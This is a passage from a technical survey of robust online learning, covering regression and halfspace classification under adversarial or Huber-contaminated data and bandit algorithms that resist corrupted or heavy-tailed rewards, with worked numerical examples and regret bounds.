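The relaxation solves for averages instead of a single solution. Given a probability distribution over the permitted choices of w and the weights, with every weight equal to 0 or 1, any product of these unknowns has an average value. The relaxation has one variable for the average of each product of up to four unknowns, such as a₁w₂ or a₁a₃w₂². These variables must satisfy conditions that the averages of any actual distribution would satisfy. For instance, the average of the square of any polynomial of degree two or less cannot be negative. These conditions form a semidefinite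 program, and the algorithm returns the average of w.

The averages found by solving the relaxed problem may not belong to any actual distribution. But the true solution satisfies all the constraints, so the minimum of the relaxed problem is no higher than the true solution's loss. There is no such guarantee for a point where SCRAM stops.

This comparison is what extends the result to every ε below one half. The loss of the true solution consists only of honest noise. Any extra loss that the answer has on honest rounds must therefore fall on the rounds that the weights removed. The honest rounds hold a share 1 − ε of E², but the removed rounds hold at most ε. With bounded noise and plenty of data,

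√(1 − ε) E ≤ √ε (E + σ), so E ≤ σ√ε / (√(1 − ε) − √ε).

At ε = 0.4, this bound is about 4.5σ. For small ε it is of order √ε instead of ε, so Chen and colleagues use SCRAM there. Each step of the argument is simple enough to hold for the relaxed averages too, so products of four unknowns suffice, while earlier sum-of-squares methods for robust regression used higher degrees.

### From one dataset to a stream

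An online learner could run SCRAM on all past rounds and predict with the result, but that fit is only accurate for inputs like the past ones. An adversary who sees the fit can choose inputs in directions where it is poor. Chen and colleagues instead use SCRAM to check the current predictor and rule out bad ones for good. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate predictors, initially all those of length at most R, and a current predictor w from the middle of that set. It then repeats these steps:

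1. Predict w·xₜ, observe the response, and add the round to the current batch.
2. Run SCRAM on the batch to get a robust fit v.
3. Compute φ(w), the average of ((w − v)·x)² over the inputs in the batch. This measures how much the predictions of w and v differ.
4. If the batch has at least N rounds and φ(w) is at least a threshold C, discard every candidate u for which ∇φ(w)·(u − w) > 0. Then pick a new w from the middle of the remaining set and start an empty batch.

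Step 4 cuts the candidate set along a plane through w and discards the side on which φ increases.

In one dimension, the candidate set is an interval and each cut removes half of it. The table traces an example with w* = 6, R = 10, N = 1,000 and C = 0.5. Until round 2,000, nine in ten inputs are 0.1 and the rest are 1. From then on, every input is 1.

| Rounds | Current w | Robust fit v | φ(w) at the end | Result |
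|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 0 | 5.9 | 3.79 | Discard everything below 0 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 5 | 6.0 | 0.11 | Keep w |
| 2,001–2,782 | 5 | 6.0 | 0.50 | Discard everything below 5 |
| 2,783–3,782 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 1.96 | Discard everything above 7.5 |
| 3,783 onwards | 6.25 | 6.0 | 0.06 | Keep w |

In the first batch, the average of x² is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, so φ(0) = 0.109 × 5.9² = 3.79. The slope of φ at 0 is 2 × 0.109 × (0 − 5.9), or about −1.3, so φ increases to the left and the algorithm discards the negative numbers. The new w is 5, the midpoint of what remains. It is still off by 1, but this hardly matters while most inputs are small, so the algorithm keeps it until the larger inputs make the error matter more.

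The algorithm never discards w* or any predictor very close to it. Because φ is convex, it is higher at every discarded candidate than at w, and therefore above C. SCRAM guarantees that v is close to w* on the inputs in the batch, so φ(w*) is small. Chen and colleagues set C just high enough that φ stays at or below C throughout a ball of radius r = 1/T around w*.

The number of cuts is limited because each cut through the middle removes a substantial part of the candidate set, but the set always contains the ball around w*. Chen and colleagues use a cutting-plane method by Vaidya, which finds a point inside the ball after at most on the order of d log(RdT) cuts. In one dimension, with R = 1,000 and a million rounds, repeated halving takes about 30 cuts.

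### The regret bound

Clean regret has two parts. After each cut, the learner may use a bad predictor for up to N rounds before it can detect the problem, with a squared error of at most 4R² in each. Once a batch has N rounds, the predictor stays in use only while φ(w) is below C, which keeps its average squared error below 4C. Adding up both parts gives regret of order

N d R² log(RT) + CT.

The threshold C has to be about as large as SCRAM's squared error on N rounds, which is σ²ε² log(1/ε) plus terms that shrink as N grows. Larger batches therefore lower C but delay the detection of bad predictors. Chen and colleagues balance the two effects with N = (T/d)^(2/3). If ε is not close to one half and σ is at most R, the clean regret is with high probability of order

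σ²ε² log(1/ε) T + ε^(3/4) Rσ d^(1/6) T^(5/6) + R² d^(1/3) T^(2/3),

leaving out logarithms in the last two terms. As ε approaches one half, the constant grows like 1/(1 − 2ε)². If the true responses deviate from a linear function by up to μ, the regret also includes a term of order μ²T.

The first term does not depend on R and matches the unavoidable ε²σ²T apart from the factor log(1/ε). The other terms grow with R and can dominate for many rounds. With d = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the first term becomes the largest after about 2 × 10¹¹ rounds if R = 10, and after about 2 × 10²³ if R = 1,000.

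But the bound becomes useful much earlier. When every input is 1 and R is 1,000, least squares can have a squared error of 40,000 in every round, and the bound, averaged over rounds, falls below that after about 16,000 rounds. These figures ignore constants and most logarithms, which would raise them, but they come from an upper bound, so the algorithm may do better.

### Unlimited dimensions

The number of cuts grows with d, so the method doesn't work for kernel regression, which represents each input by a very large or even infinite number of features. For kernel regression, Chen and colleagues replace the cuts with gradient descent. When w fails the check, the algorithm takes a small step against the gradient of φ.

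The regret bound for online gradient descent limits the number of steps. The φ from each failed check serves as the loss in one round of a separate online learning problem. If V checks fail, the predictors' total loss exceeds that of w* by at most O(R²√V). The algorithm now counts a check as failed only if φ(w) is at least 2C, while φ(w*) is at most C, so each failure adds at least C to the difference. Therefore CV is O(R²√V), which means V is O(R⁴/C²). As in Hopkins and colleagues' analysis of the filter, the algorithm itself generates the losses, and the regret bound shows that it makes progress.

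The clean regret is then of order

σ²ε² log(1/ε) T + ε^(3/4) Rσ T^(9/10) + (R²/ε) T^(4/5),

again without logarithms in the last two terms. The dimension has disappeared, but the other terms shrink more slowly relative to T. The last term also grows as ε falls, so when there is very little corruption it is better to run the algorithm with a larger ε than the true one.

### Running time and evidence

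The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is slow. As written, it reruns SCRAM after every round, and each run solves a series of semidefinite programs with one variable per round in the batch. The sum-of-squares version is much slower. For a batch of just 1,000 rounds in one dimension, it must compute about 40 billion averages.

Stronger assumptions allow faster methods. For Gaussian inputs under Huber contamination, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives an offline algorithm that runs in almost linear time with error of order εσ. *A Piecewise Lyapunov Analysis of Sub-quadratic SGD* (2025) studies online regression with one gradient step per round, using losses that grow only linearly for large errors, such as the Huber loss. It allows a broad class of input distributions and any corruption rate below 1, but requires independent draws from one distribution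 and oblivious corruption. An adversary who corrupts only the common inputs, as in the example that defeats every convex loss, is not oblivious. *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution* (2022) also assumes an oblivious adversary so that the Huber loss works for a wide range of inputs, but it studies a fixed dataset.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs an upper bound on ε to set both the spectral constraint and the threshold C. If the bound is too low, the honest weights may violate the constraint, and the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too high, the error grows with the bound instead of the true ε. The threshold also depends on R, σ and T. By contrast, *A spectral least-squares-type method for heavy-tailed corrupted regression with unknown covariance* (2022) notes that when only the responses are corrupt, optimal estimators based on Huber-type losses can adapt to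 an unknown ε. Those estimators require well-spread inputs, and it is unclear whether similar adaptation is possible without them.

There is little evidence about how well the method works in practice. Moitra calls it "simple and practical", but the paper contains no experiments. Moitra's talk describes one synthetic test, with 10,000 points in 500 dimensions, R = 1, σ = 0.1 and some features that are rare but predictive. In that test, the adversary only sets a random fraction of the responses to zero, which is far from the worst it could do.

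Barik and colleagues' regression test of LEARN also corrupted randomly chosen rounds, with noise of only σ = 0.001, but its false responses were random numbers rather than values chosen to do damage. LEARN needs much less computation than SCRAM. However, its guarantee requires strong convexity, which the squared error on a single input has only with an added penalty on w.

### Online classification with Massart noise

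In classification, the responses are labels of +1 or −1. A halfspace is a classifier that predicts the sign of w·x. Under Massart noise, the true label is the sign of w*·x, but it is flipped with a probability that can vary by input and is at most ε, where ε < 1/2. Moitra describes this as roughly the classification version of Huber-contaminated responses, since an adversary could produce it by controlling a random fraction ε of the labels.

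Noise rates often vary in practice. Surveys, for example, can be less reliable for some demographic groups than others. Moitra reports tests on income data for about 48,800 people, in which the researchers added noise to the labels of everyone outside a target group. Many standard methods, including logistic regression, amplified the bias in the data.

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first efficient offline algorithm that works for any distribution of inputs, with an error rate only slightly above ε. Researchers had asked whether one existed since 1988. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the result to inputs that an adversary picks one at a time. Their algorithm makes at most

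εT + O(T^(3/4)/γ)

mistakes in expectation. Here w* has length 1, the inputs have length at most 1, and the margin γ is the smallest value of |w*·x|. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the second term falls below the first after about 100 million rounds, ignoring constants. The margin is essential. Without it, an adversary can make any learner wrong in every round, even if no labels are flipped.

The algorithm is online gradient descent with the leaky ReLU loss. The loss of w is (1 − ε)|w·x| on an example it misclassifies and −ε|w·x| on one it classifies correctly. If a label is flipped with probability p, the expected loss of w* is (p − ε)|w*·x|, which is never positive when p ≤ ε. But a low total loss does not guarantee few mistakes, because the adversary can choose inputs so close to the learner's current boundary that |w·x| is tiny and each mistake adds almost nothing to the loss.

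Offline algorithms can avoid this problem by searching the data for a band around the boundary where the classifier does badly. An online learner has only the current example, so Diakonikolas and colleagues divide each loss by the current value of |w·x|. Every mistake then costs 1 − ε and every correct answer earns ε. After m mistakes in T rounds, the learner's total loss is

(1 − ε)m − ε(T − m) = m − εT.

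The expected total loss of w* is still at most zero, so on average m exceeds εT by at most the regret of gradient descent. The divisor has a minimum value to prevent huge gradients when |w·x| is close to zero, which is why the extra term grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T.

This algorithm requires less than the regression method. It needs only one gradient step per round, its mistake bound does not depend on the dimension, and the probability of a label need not follow a particular formula. But it still needs a fixed w* and an upper bound on ε.

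Its guarantee is also weaker than a regret bound. If half the inputs have no noise and the other half have a flip rate of 0.2, w* is wrong 10% of the time, but the algorithm may be wrong 20%. An older, slow algorithm makes at most a logarithmic number of mistakes more than the best halfspace. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that no efficient algorithm can do much better than εT mistakes in general.

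### Moving targets and arbitrary responses

*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption that w* is fixed. The distribution of examples can change by up to Δ in total variation distance each round. The algorithm uses a version of the same reweighted loss to learn a new halfspace in each block of about Δ^(−2/3) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. It uses half of each block to generate candidates and the other half to choose the best one. After the first few blocks, its error rate is at most ε plus a term of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, up to logarithmic factors.

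The main difficulty was that a tiny change in the distribution can come with a large change in w*, for instance if few inputs lie in the region where the old and new halfspaces disagree. Ma and colleagues therefore track the prediction errors rather than the distance between successive targets. With unlimited computing time, the extra error could be of order √Δ, or 0.001 instead of 0.01 for Δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring the margin. They give evidence that efficient algorithms can't achieve this, even when every label has the same flip rate. Their model allows the target to move, but it requires the examples to be drawn independently, so an adversary can't choose the inputs.

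Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, drop the assumption of a true linear function and allow any bounded responses. The inputs must be smooth, meaning that no input can be more than K times as likely as it would be under some fixed but unknown distribution. For a class of functions with complexity p (its pseudo-dimension), they prove a regret of order √(pKT), up to logarithmic factors, by running Hedge on a carefully chosen set of experts. The algorithm is not computationally efficient. A more important limitation is that the regret counts errors on false responses the same as errors on true ones, so under Huber contamination the guarantee only compares the learner with the least-squares fit to the corrupted data.

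## What can be guaranteed when only the chosen action's reward is seen?

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. For example, a website that shows a visitor one advertisement can't observe how that visitor would have reacted to the others. In online regression, by contrast, the learner sees a response to every input, even if some responses are false. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner picks one of K actions, or arms, in each round, and each arm gives random rewards with an unknown mean. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, trace the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials. An action's gap, Δ, is the best mean minus the action's own mean, so regret grows by Δ each time the learner picks that action.

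In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x of d features, and its mean reward is θ*·x for an unknown vector θ*. Trying one action therefore gives information about similar ones. In a contextual bandit, the features and the best action change from round to round, for instance because each round has a different visitor.

### How false rewards eliminate the best action

Learners usually keep a confidence interval around each action's average reward. Active arm elimination tries the actions in turn and drops one when its interval lies entirely below another's. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method instead picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end, so it chooses actions whose average rewards look high or are still uncertain.

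Lykouris and colleagues point out that both methods base most of their decisions on a few early observations. Suppose a website recommends one of two restaurants to each of T = 1,000,000 visitors. Restaurant A pleases 60% of its customers and B pleases 50%. After n reviews of each, the intervals extend √(ln T / n) on either side of the average. If the reviews are honest, arm elimination drops B after about 5,500 reviews of each, for a total regret of about 550.

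Suppose a saboteur makes every early review of A bad and every early review of B good. The averages are then 0 and 1, and the algorithm drops A after 56 reviews of each. The saboteur needs to change only about 62 reviews, because many of A's would have been bad and many of B's good anyway. The website recommends B to everyone else, and the regret is about 100,000. A's average can't recover, because under bandit feedback a dropped action produces no more data. In the expert problem it would recover, because the learner would see both restaurants' reviews in every round.

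UCB never drops an action for good, but it retries actions that look bad so rarely that an attacker can falsify those rewards too. Agrawal and colleagues cite several attacks in which the number of false rewards grows only logarithmically with T, or more slowly, while the regret grows in proportion to T. Algorithms designed for fully adversarial rewards resist these attacks, but their regret typically grows like √T even when the rewards are uncorrupted random draws, whereas UCB's grows like log T.

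### Heavy-tailed rewards

Bandit researchers first borrowed estimators from robust statistics to handle rare large rewards, not false ones. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) observed that UCB needs only a good estimate of each mean with a valid confidence interval, so they kept the algorithm and changed the estimator.

UCB relies on its intervals in every round, so in round t they may fail with a probability of only about 1/t². If the rewards have a finite variance but heavy tails, the ordinary mean is too unreliable for this. Its interval has to widen in proportion to t, while a robust estimator's widens only like √log t. Bubeck and colleagues studied three robust estimators:

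- The truncated mean replaces rewards above a slowly rising threshold with zero. It therefore depends on where zero lies, and adding the same constant to all rewards can change the learner's choices.
- Median-of-means, the median of group averages, doesn't have this problem.
- Catoni's estimator is the value at which the deviations of the rewards above and below it balance, after a function that grows no faster than a logarithm has shrunk the large ones. Under the Huber loss, by contrast, a reward's pull stops growing completely.

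The table gives their guarantees for round 1,000, after 500 tries of an action whose rewards have a variance of 1. (For the truncated mean, the average squared reward must be at most 1.)

| Estimator | Interval half-width | Regret from an action with a small gap Δ | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 77 | Grows like a power of T | Constant |
| Truncated mean | 0.66 | 32(ln T)/Δ | Constant |
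| Median-of-means | 2.3 | 384(ln T)/Δ | Grows like log t |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.33 | 8(ln T)/Δ | All past rewards |

With any of the three robust estimators, regret grows at the same rate as for bounded rewards. Catoni's estimator has the best constants, but it requires a known bound on the variance and storing every reward.

If the variance is infinite and only a q-th moment is finite, for some q between 1 and 2, regret is still logarithmic in T, but its dependence on the gap worsens from 1/Δ to 1/Δ^(1/(q−1)). For q = 1.5 and Δ = 0.1, the factor is 100 instead of 10. No algorithm can avoid this worse dependence. In Bubeck and colleagues' example for these values, one action gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.8% and the other gives 25 with probability 0.4%. Their means are 0.2 and 0.1, but the learner can see only zeros for hundreds of rounds.

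### Why the interval stops shrinking under contamination

Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, study Huber contamination of the rewards. Their example is a survey comparing salaries across university departments, where some respondents report the wrong currency or a yearly figure instead of a monthly one. If salaries range up to a million dollars and each answer is false with probability ε = 0.1, false answers within that range can move the mean by 100,000 dollars.

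The learner can avoid such large errors by using medians, but its confidence interval then needs two parts, one for chance and one for the contamination. If someone adds a fraction ε of arbitrarily large values to a distribution, the median of the mixture is the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the original distribution. For ε = 0.05 this is the 52.6% quantile, which for a bell curve lies 0.066 standard deviations above the median. The learner cannot tell whether this shift has happened, however much data it collects. The table shows the 99% interval for one action with σ = 1, using Altschuler and colleagues' bound.

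| Times the learner has tried the action | Half-width for the mean, honest rewards | Half-width for the median, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.103 | 0.330 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.148 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.074 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.066 |

An adversary can lower the best action's median reward by 0.066 and raise another's by the same amount, so the learner can't reliably tell two actions apart if their true medians differ by less than about 0.13. Altschuler and colleagues subtract both shifts from the true gap between the medians and call the result the effective gap. The number of rounds needed to find the best action grows like one over the square of the effective gap, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. For a true gap of 0.2, the effective gap is 0.068, and the search takes nearly nine times as long as with uncorrupted rewards. If the adversary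 can see the rewards before choosing which to falsify, each median can shift by 0.126 instead of 0.066, even though the adversary still falsifies a fraction ε of them on average.

Arm elimination needs little change to work with these wider intervals. Altschuler and colleagues' elimination method works with any estimator that has a valid interval, so the trimmed mean would also work. Some faster algorithms fail because they may discard the best action as long as a nearly equal one remains. With uncorrupted rewards, the small losses from these exchanges add up to a small total, but under contamination each exchange can lose another 0.13.

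Altschuler and colleagues only try to identify the best action. They consider cumulative regret a poor goal when false rewards can be arbitrarily large. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using clean regret. They prove that any algorithm that does well on every problem must pick an inferior action at least (log T)/κ times. Here κ measures how easily the learner can distinguish that action from one as good as the best, when an adversary contaminates both in the most confusing way. For bell-curve rewards with σ = 1, κ is zero unless the gap exceeds

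2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the bell curve. This is the same 0.13 as before. Above that gap, their median-based algorithm, CRIMED, matches the lower bound exactly as T grows, for any ε below one half. Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019), in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, had a similar aim, but according to Agrawal and colleagues their method tolerates only much smaller contamination rates. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (2020) proposes two other algorithms based on medians.

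All of this depends on an upper bound on ε. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no valid confidence interval for the mean exists without one.

### From contextual bandits to regression

Taking a median for each action requires many rewards from the same action under the same conditions, but in a contextual bandit the features may never repeat. Chen and colleagues therefore predict rewards with the robust online regression method from the previous section, which still works when the learner's own choices determine its inputs.

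In each round, nature picks a feature vector for every action, possibly based on all earlier rounds. The learner then picks an action and suffers a loss whose expected value is linear in that action's features. With probability ε, an adversary who has seen the learner's choice replaces the loss the learner observes.

The learner chooses actions by a rule called SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin developed for honest losses:

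1. Use the regression method to predict a loss ŷ(a) for each action, and call the action with the lowest prediction b.
2. Give every other action a the probability 1/(K + γ(ŷ(a) − ŷ(b))), where γ controls how strongly the rule favours b.
3. Give b the remaining probability, draw an action, and pass its features and observed loss to the regression method.

For example, with K = 3, γ = 100 and predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the probabilities are about 90%, 8% and 2%.

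The rule bounds the regret from bad choices in terms of the regression error, which the regression method keeps small. Suppose action a is truly better than action b by h, but the regression method predicts that a is worse by g. If the prediction for b is correct, the prediction for a is off by g + h. The rule picks a with probability about 1/(γg), so the expected squared error is about (g + h)²/(γg). Since (g + h)² ≥ 4gh, this is at least 4h/γ. The regret h from choosing b is therefore at most γ/4 times the expected squared error.

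The rule also has to spend some rounds on actions that really are worse. It picks an action that is worse by g with a probability of at most 1/(γg), which costs at most 1/γ. Combining the two effects for all K actions, Foster and Rakhlin bound the regret over T rounds by

(γ/4) × S + 2KT/γ,

where S is the total squared error of the predictions for the chosen actions, measured against the true mean losses. If γ is about 2√(KT/S), this is of order √(KTS). False losses affect the bound only through S, so the argument carries over to contaminated data.

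S is the clean regret of the regression method, whose main term is σ²ε² log(1/ε)T. The clean regret of the bandit learner is thus of order

σε√(K log(1/ε)) T,

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. With σ = 1, ε = 0.05 and K = 10, this is about 0.27 per round before constants, and it doesn't depend on the range R of the true losses. But the slower terms do depend on R, and one of them grows like T^(11/12). Halving that term's share of the regret per round takes about 4,000 times as many rounds.

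The factor √K also arises from handling arbitrary features. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit with bell-curve noise, the median method loses at most about 0.13 per round in the long run, however many actions there are.

### Limiting the total corruption

The restaurant saboteur changed only 62 reviews out of a million, but they all came at the start. Huber contamination doesn't cover this attack because it assumes that false rewards occur at random. A corruption budget C limits only the total size of the changes, so they can come at any time.

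Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm runs several copies of arm elimination and picks one at random to make each decision. Some copies play often and learn quickly, while others play rarely. A copy that plays once in 500 rounds receives, on average, 1/500 of the corruption. If the total corruption C is 500, that copy receives about 1, which slightly wider confidence intervals can account for. When a slow copy eliminates an action, all the faster ones do too. The learner doesn't need to know C, because whatever C is, some copy is slow enough. Picking the copy at random also keeps an adversary from predicting the next action and using that to decide when to corrupt the rewards.

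For each inferior action, this method's regret is of order (KC + log T)/Δ, times another logarithm. With K = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 500, the corruption term is 50,000 per inferior action. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced the regret due to corruption to a single additional term of order KC, or 5,000 in total. Lykouris and colleagues prove that any algorithm with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted rewards must have some linear dependence on C.

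*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) also obtains an additional term of order KC when the learner ranks items in a list. Its estimator reverses the order of median-of-means. It divides an item's records into random blocks, averages the blocks' medians, and corrects for the resulting bias. If at most a tenth of the records are false, the chance that half of a given block is false falls exponentially with the block's size.

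### Weighting by uncertainty

Linear bandits allow a subtler attack, because one false reward affects the predictions for many actions. The standard algorithm, OFUL, estimates θ* by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large estimates. It then picks the action with the highest value of x·θ̂ + βu(x). Here θ̂ is the estimate and u(x) measures how uncertain the learner is about action x:

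u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), with Σ = I + Σₛ wₛxₛxₛᵀ,

where the sum runs over past rounds s and every weight wₛ is 1. The more data the learner has in the direction of x, the smaller u(x) becomes.

If the adversary's changes add up to C, they can shift the prediction for an action x by up to Cu(x). The learner has to increase β by C to allow for this, and the regret bound becomes d√T + C√(dT), ignoring logarithms. With d = 10, a million rounds and C = 500, the second term is about 1.6 million, so the bound is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds.

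He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead give each observation the weight

wₜ = min(1, α/u(xₜ)).

Rewards from unfamiliar actions therefore count for less. They would otherwise influence the estimate most, as the early reviews did in the restaurant example. A change of size c in round t can now shift the prediction for any action x by at most wₜu(xₜ)cu(x), which is at most αcu(x). All the changes together can shift it by at most αCu(x). Ordinary noise already requires β to be about √d, so with α = √d/C, the corruption at most doubles β.

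The lower weights make learning slower, but the total cost is limited. The regret in each round is at most about √d × u(xₜ). A standard result bounds the sum of wₜu(xₜ)² over all rounds by about d, up to a logarithm. The rounds then fall into two groups:

- Where the weight is 1, the sum of u(xₜ) is at most √(dT) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives a regret of d√T.
- Where the weight is below 1, u(xₜ) equals wₜu(xₜ)²/α. These values add up to at most d/α = √d × C, which gives a regret of dC.

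The total is of order d√T + dC. In the example, this is 10,000 + 5,000, ignoring logarithms.

No algorithm can do much better. The d√T term is necessary even with uncorrupted rewards, and an example with d separate actions shows why the dC term is too. One action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The adversary reports 0 the first C times the learner picks the good action. Until then, all actions look the same, so the learner may have to try each of them about C times.

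The adversary in this example, called a strong adversary, sees the learner's choice before falsifying the reward, and only changes to the chosen action's reward count towards C. Lykouris and colleagues study a weak adversary, which has to fix its changes before the learner draws an action. Its budget counts the largest change to any action in each round. With C measured this way, the best possible corruption term against a weak adversary in linear bandits is smaller, √d × C.

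An earlier weighted method, from Zhao, Zhou and Gu's *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021), had a corruption term that grew with T. In their simulations, averaged over ten trials, it did worse than plain OFUL when no rewards were corrupted, but beat the standard methods by a large margin when the corruption level was 180 or more. The rate from He and colleagues requires choosing α to match C. If C is unknown, the learner can assume C = √T. This keeps the regret at order d√T if the true C is smaller, but that bound is not guaranteed if C is larger.

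### When the true rewards are adversarial too

So far θ* has been fixed. In an adversarial linear bandit, the true rewards are still linear in the features, but an adversary picks a new vector θₜ in every round. Corruption makes this problem harder, even though the true rewards are already adversarial. A strong adversary chooses the false reward after seeing the chosen action, so the reported rewards need not fit any vector θₜ picked beforehand. Regret is also still measured on the true rewards.

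The standard algorithms for adversarial bandits use importance weighting, which divides each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. This makes up for the rounds in which the action's reward wasn't seen, so the estimate is correct on average. However, a strong adversary can wait until the learner draws an action that had a probability of only 0.001, and changing that one reward by 1 shifts the estimate by 1,000. A weak adversary has to choose its change before the draw, so it would waste its budget in 999 of every 1,000 rounds on average.

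Liu and colleagues (2024) found an algorithm that limits the importance weights and has regret of order √(d³T) + dC. The first term is √d times larger than without corruption. For d = 100 and a million rounds, √(d³T) is a million, so the bound guarantees nothing better than choosing at random. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) removed the extra factor. For K actions, its bound is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to further logarithms. For a continuous set of actions, the bound is d√T + dC, which reduces the first term in the example to 100,000.

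The algorithm assigns each action a radius that can grow but never shrink. The radius limits how much a false reward can change the estimates, so the adversary gains nothing by waiting for a rare action. As an action's radius grows, the algorithm adds a bonus that cancels the estimation errors the corruption may have caused.

With this result, the best possible rates for fixed and adversarial rewards are the same up to logarithmic factors. But the learner must know C and T, and the method for continuous action sets replaces each set with a grid whose size is exponential in d. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same rate.

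### One attack under both models

Suppose a shop chooses between ten advertisements and records the revenue from each view. Each advertisement's mean revenue is between 0 and 1 dollar, and the noise follows a bell curve with σ = 1 dollar. Treating each advertisement as a separate dimension gives d = K = 10. The table shows the long-run regret per view that each theory allows, omitting constants and all logarithmic factors except the one in the last column's formula.

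| False rewards | Corruption budget: dC/T | Huber contamination: σε√(K log(1/ε)) |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 of a million, each off by $1 | $0.001 | No guarantee |
| A random 5%, each off by $1 | $0.50 | $0.27 |
| A random 5%, each off by $100 | $50 | $0.27 |
| 5%, in rounds the adversary picks, each off by $1 | $0.50 | No guarantee |

The worst advertisement costs the shop at most $1 per view, so a bound of $50 guarantees nothing. Ignoring implausibly large rewards would help, but even if the shop limited every change to $6, the bound would be $3, which is still above $1. Under Huber contamination, the size of the false rewards doesn't matter.

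The timing of the false rewards affects how they are spread over the advertisements. If they fall in random rounds, about 5% of each advertisement's data is false. An adversary who picks the rounds can place all 50,000 false rewards on the best advertisement. If the shop has shown that advertisement only 50,000 times, all its data is false.

The table omits terms that vanish as T grows. After a million views, these terms add about $0.01 to the budget bound but nearly $0.90 to the Huber bound, where they also shrink much more slowly. For a problem this simple, the shop would do better with medians, which need far less data and have a long-run regret of about $0.13 per view when the corruption is randomly timed.

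### Heavy tails in linear and contextual bandits

Median-of-means is hard to use when the actions have features. The first method for this case, by Medina and Yang (2016), chose the same action with the same features many times in a row to obtain each median. Even with finite variance, its regret grew like T^(3/4). *Nearly Optimal Regret for Stochastic Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoids relying on one estimate of θ* for all actions, because an estimate can be accurate for one action and not for another. If θ* = (0.5, 0.5), for example, the estimate (0.5, 0) predicts the correct mean reward of 0.5 for the action (1, 0), but predicts 0 instead of 0.5 for (0, 1). The paper's algorithms take medians or truncate separately for each action, and their regret is of order √d × T^(1/q), up to logarithms, when the noise has a finite q-th moment. The learner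 has to know T in advance.

Kang and Kim (2023), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandit with Huber Regression*, reach the same order without knowing T. Huber regression requires inputs that vary in every direction, and a learner that always chooses the action that looks best may not collect such data. Their algorithm therefore tries each action at fixed times, about log T times in all. It uses only the data from these rounds to rule out clearly inferior actions, then chooses among the rest with an estimate from all the data. The guarantee assumes that the features are independent draws from one distribution and that each action either is never the best or has a positive probability of being the best by a clear margin. Chen and colleagues' reduction needs neither assumption.

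Uncorrupted rewards can also have a range R much larger than their usual spread, as when a rare outcome brings an extreme loss. The regret of typical contextual bandit algorithms grows as a power of R. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses Catoni's estimator to obtain a regret bound that depends on the sum of the reward variances over all rounds and only logarithmically on R. The method also handles nonlinear rewards. If the learner knows each round's variance, it gives noisier rounds less weight in the regression. If the variances are unknown, the bound also depends on the fourth moment of the rewards. A lower bound shows that the leading term can't be improved. Chen and colleagues similarly keep R out of their main term, but for false rewards and linear losses.

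Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, handle a strong adversary and heavy-tailed noise together. Their algorithm divides each prediction error by a scale that rises with the uncertainty u(x) and the budget C. This gives unfamiliar actions essentially the same reduced weight as in He and colleagues' method. It then applies the Huber loss to the scaled error, which limits the effect of extreme noise. If the noise has a finite q-th moment with 1 < q ≤ 2, the regret is of order

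dT^(1/q) + dT^((2−q)/(2q)) × max(1, C),

up to logarithms. For q = 2, this is the familiar d√T + dC. For q = 1.5, each unit of corruption costs T^(1/6) times as much, or ten times as much over a million rounds. The first term is also larger than the known lower bound by a factor of d^((2−q)/q), which is about 2 for q = 1.5 and d = 10.

Tani and Futami write that the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the corruption or the noise, but their theorems require the user to supply an upper bound in place of each unknown quantity. Using √T as the bound for C leaves the first term's rate unchanged.

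The main practical advance of Tani and Futami's algorithm is speed. It takes a single gradient-like step in each round, and the computation time per round depends on d but not on t. An earlier method for the same problem, GAdaOFUL, requires finite variance and solves a new optimisation problem over all past data in every round, so its computation time in round t grows like t log T.

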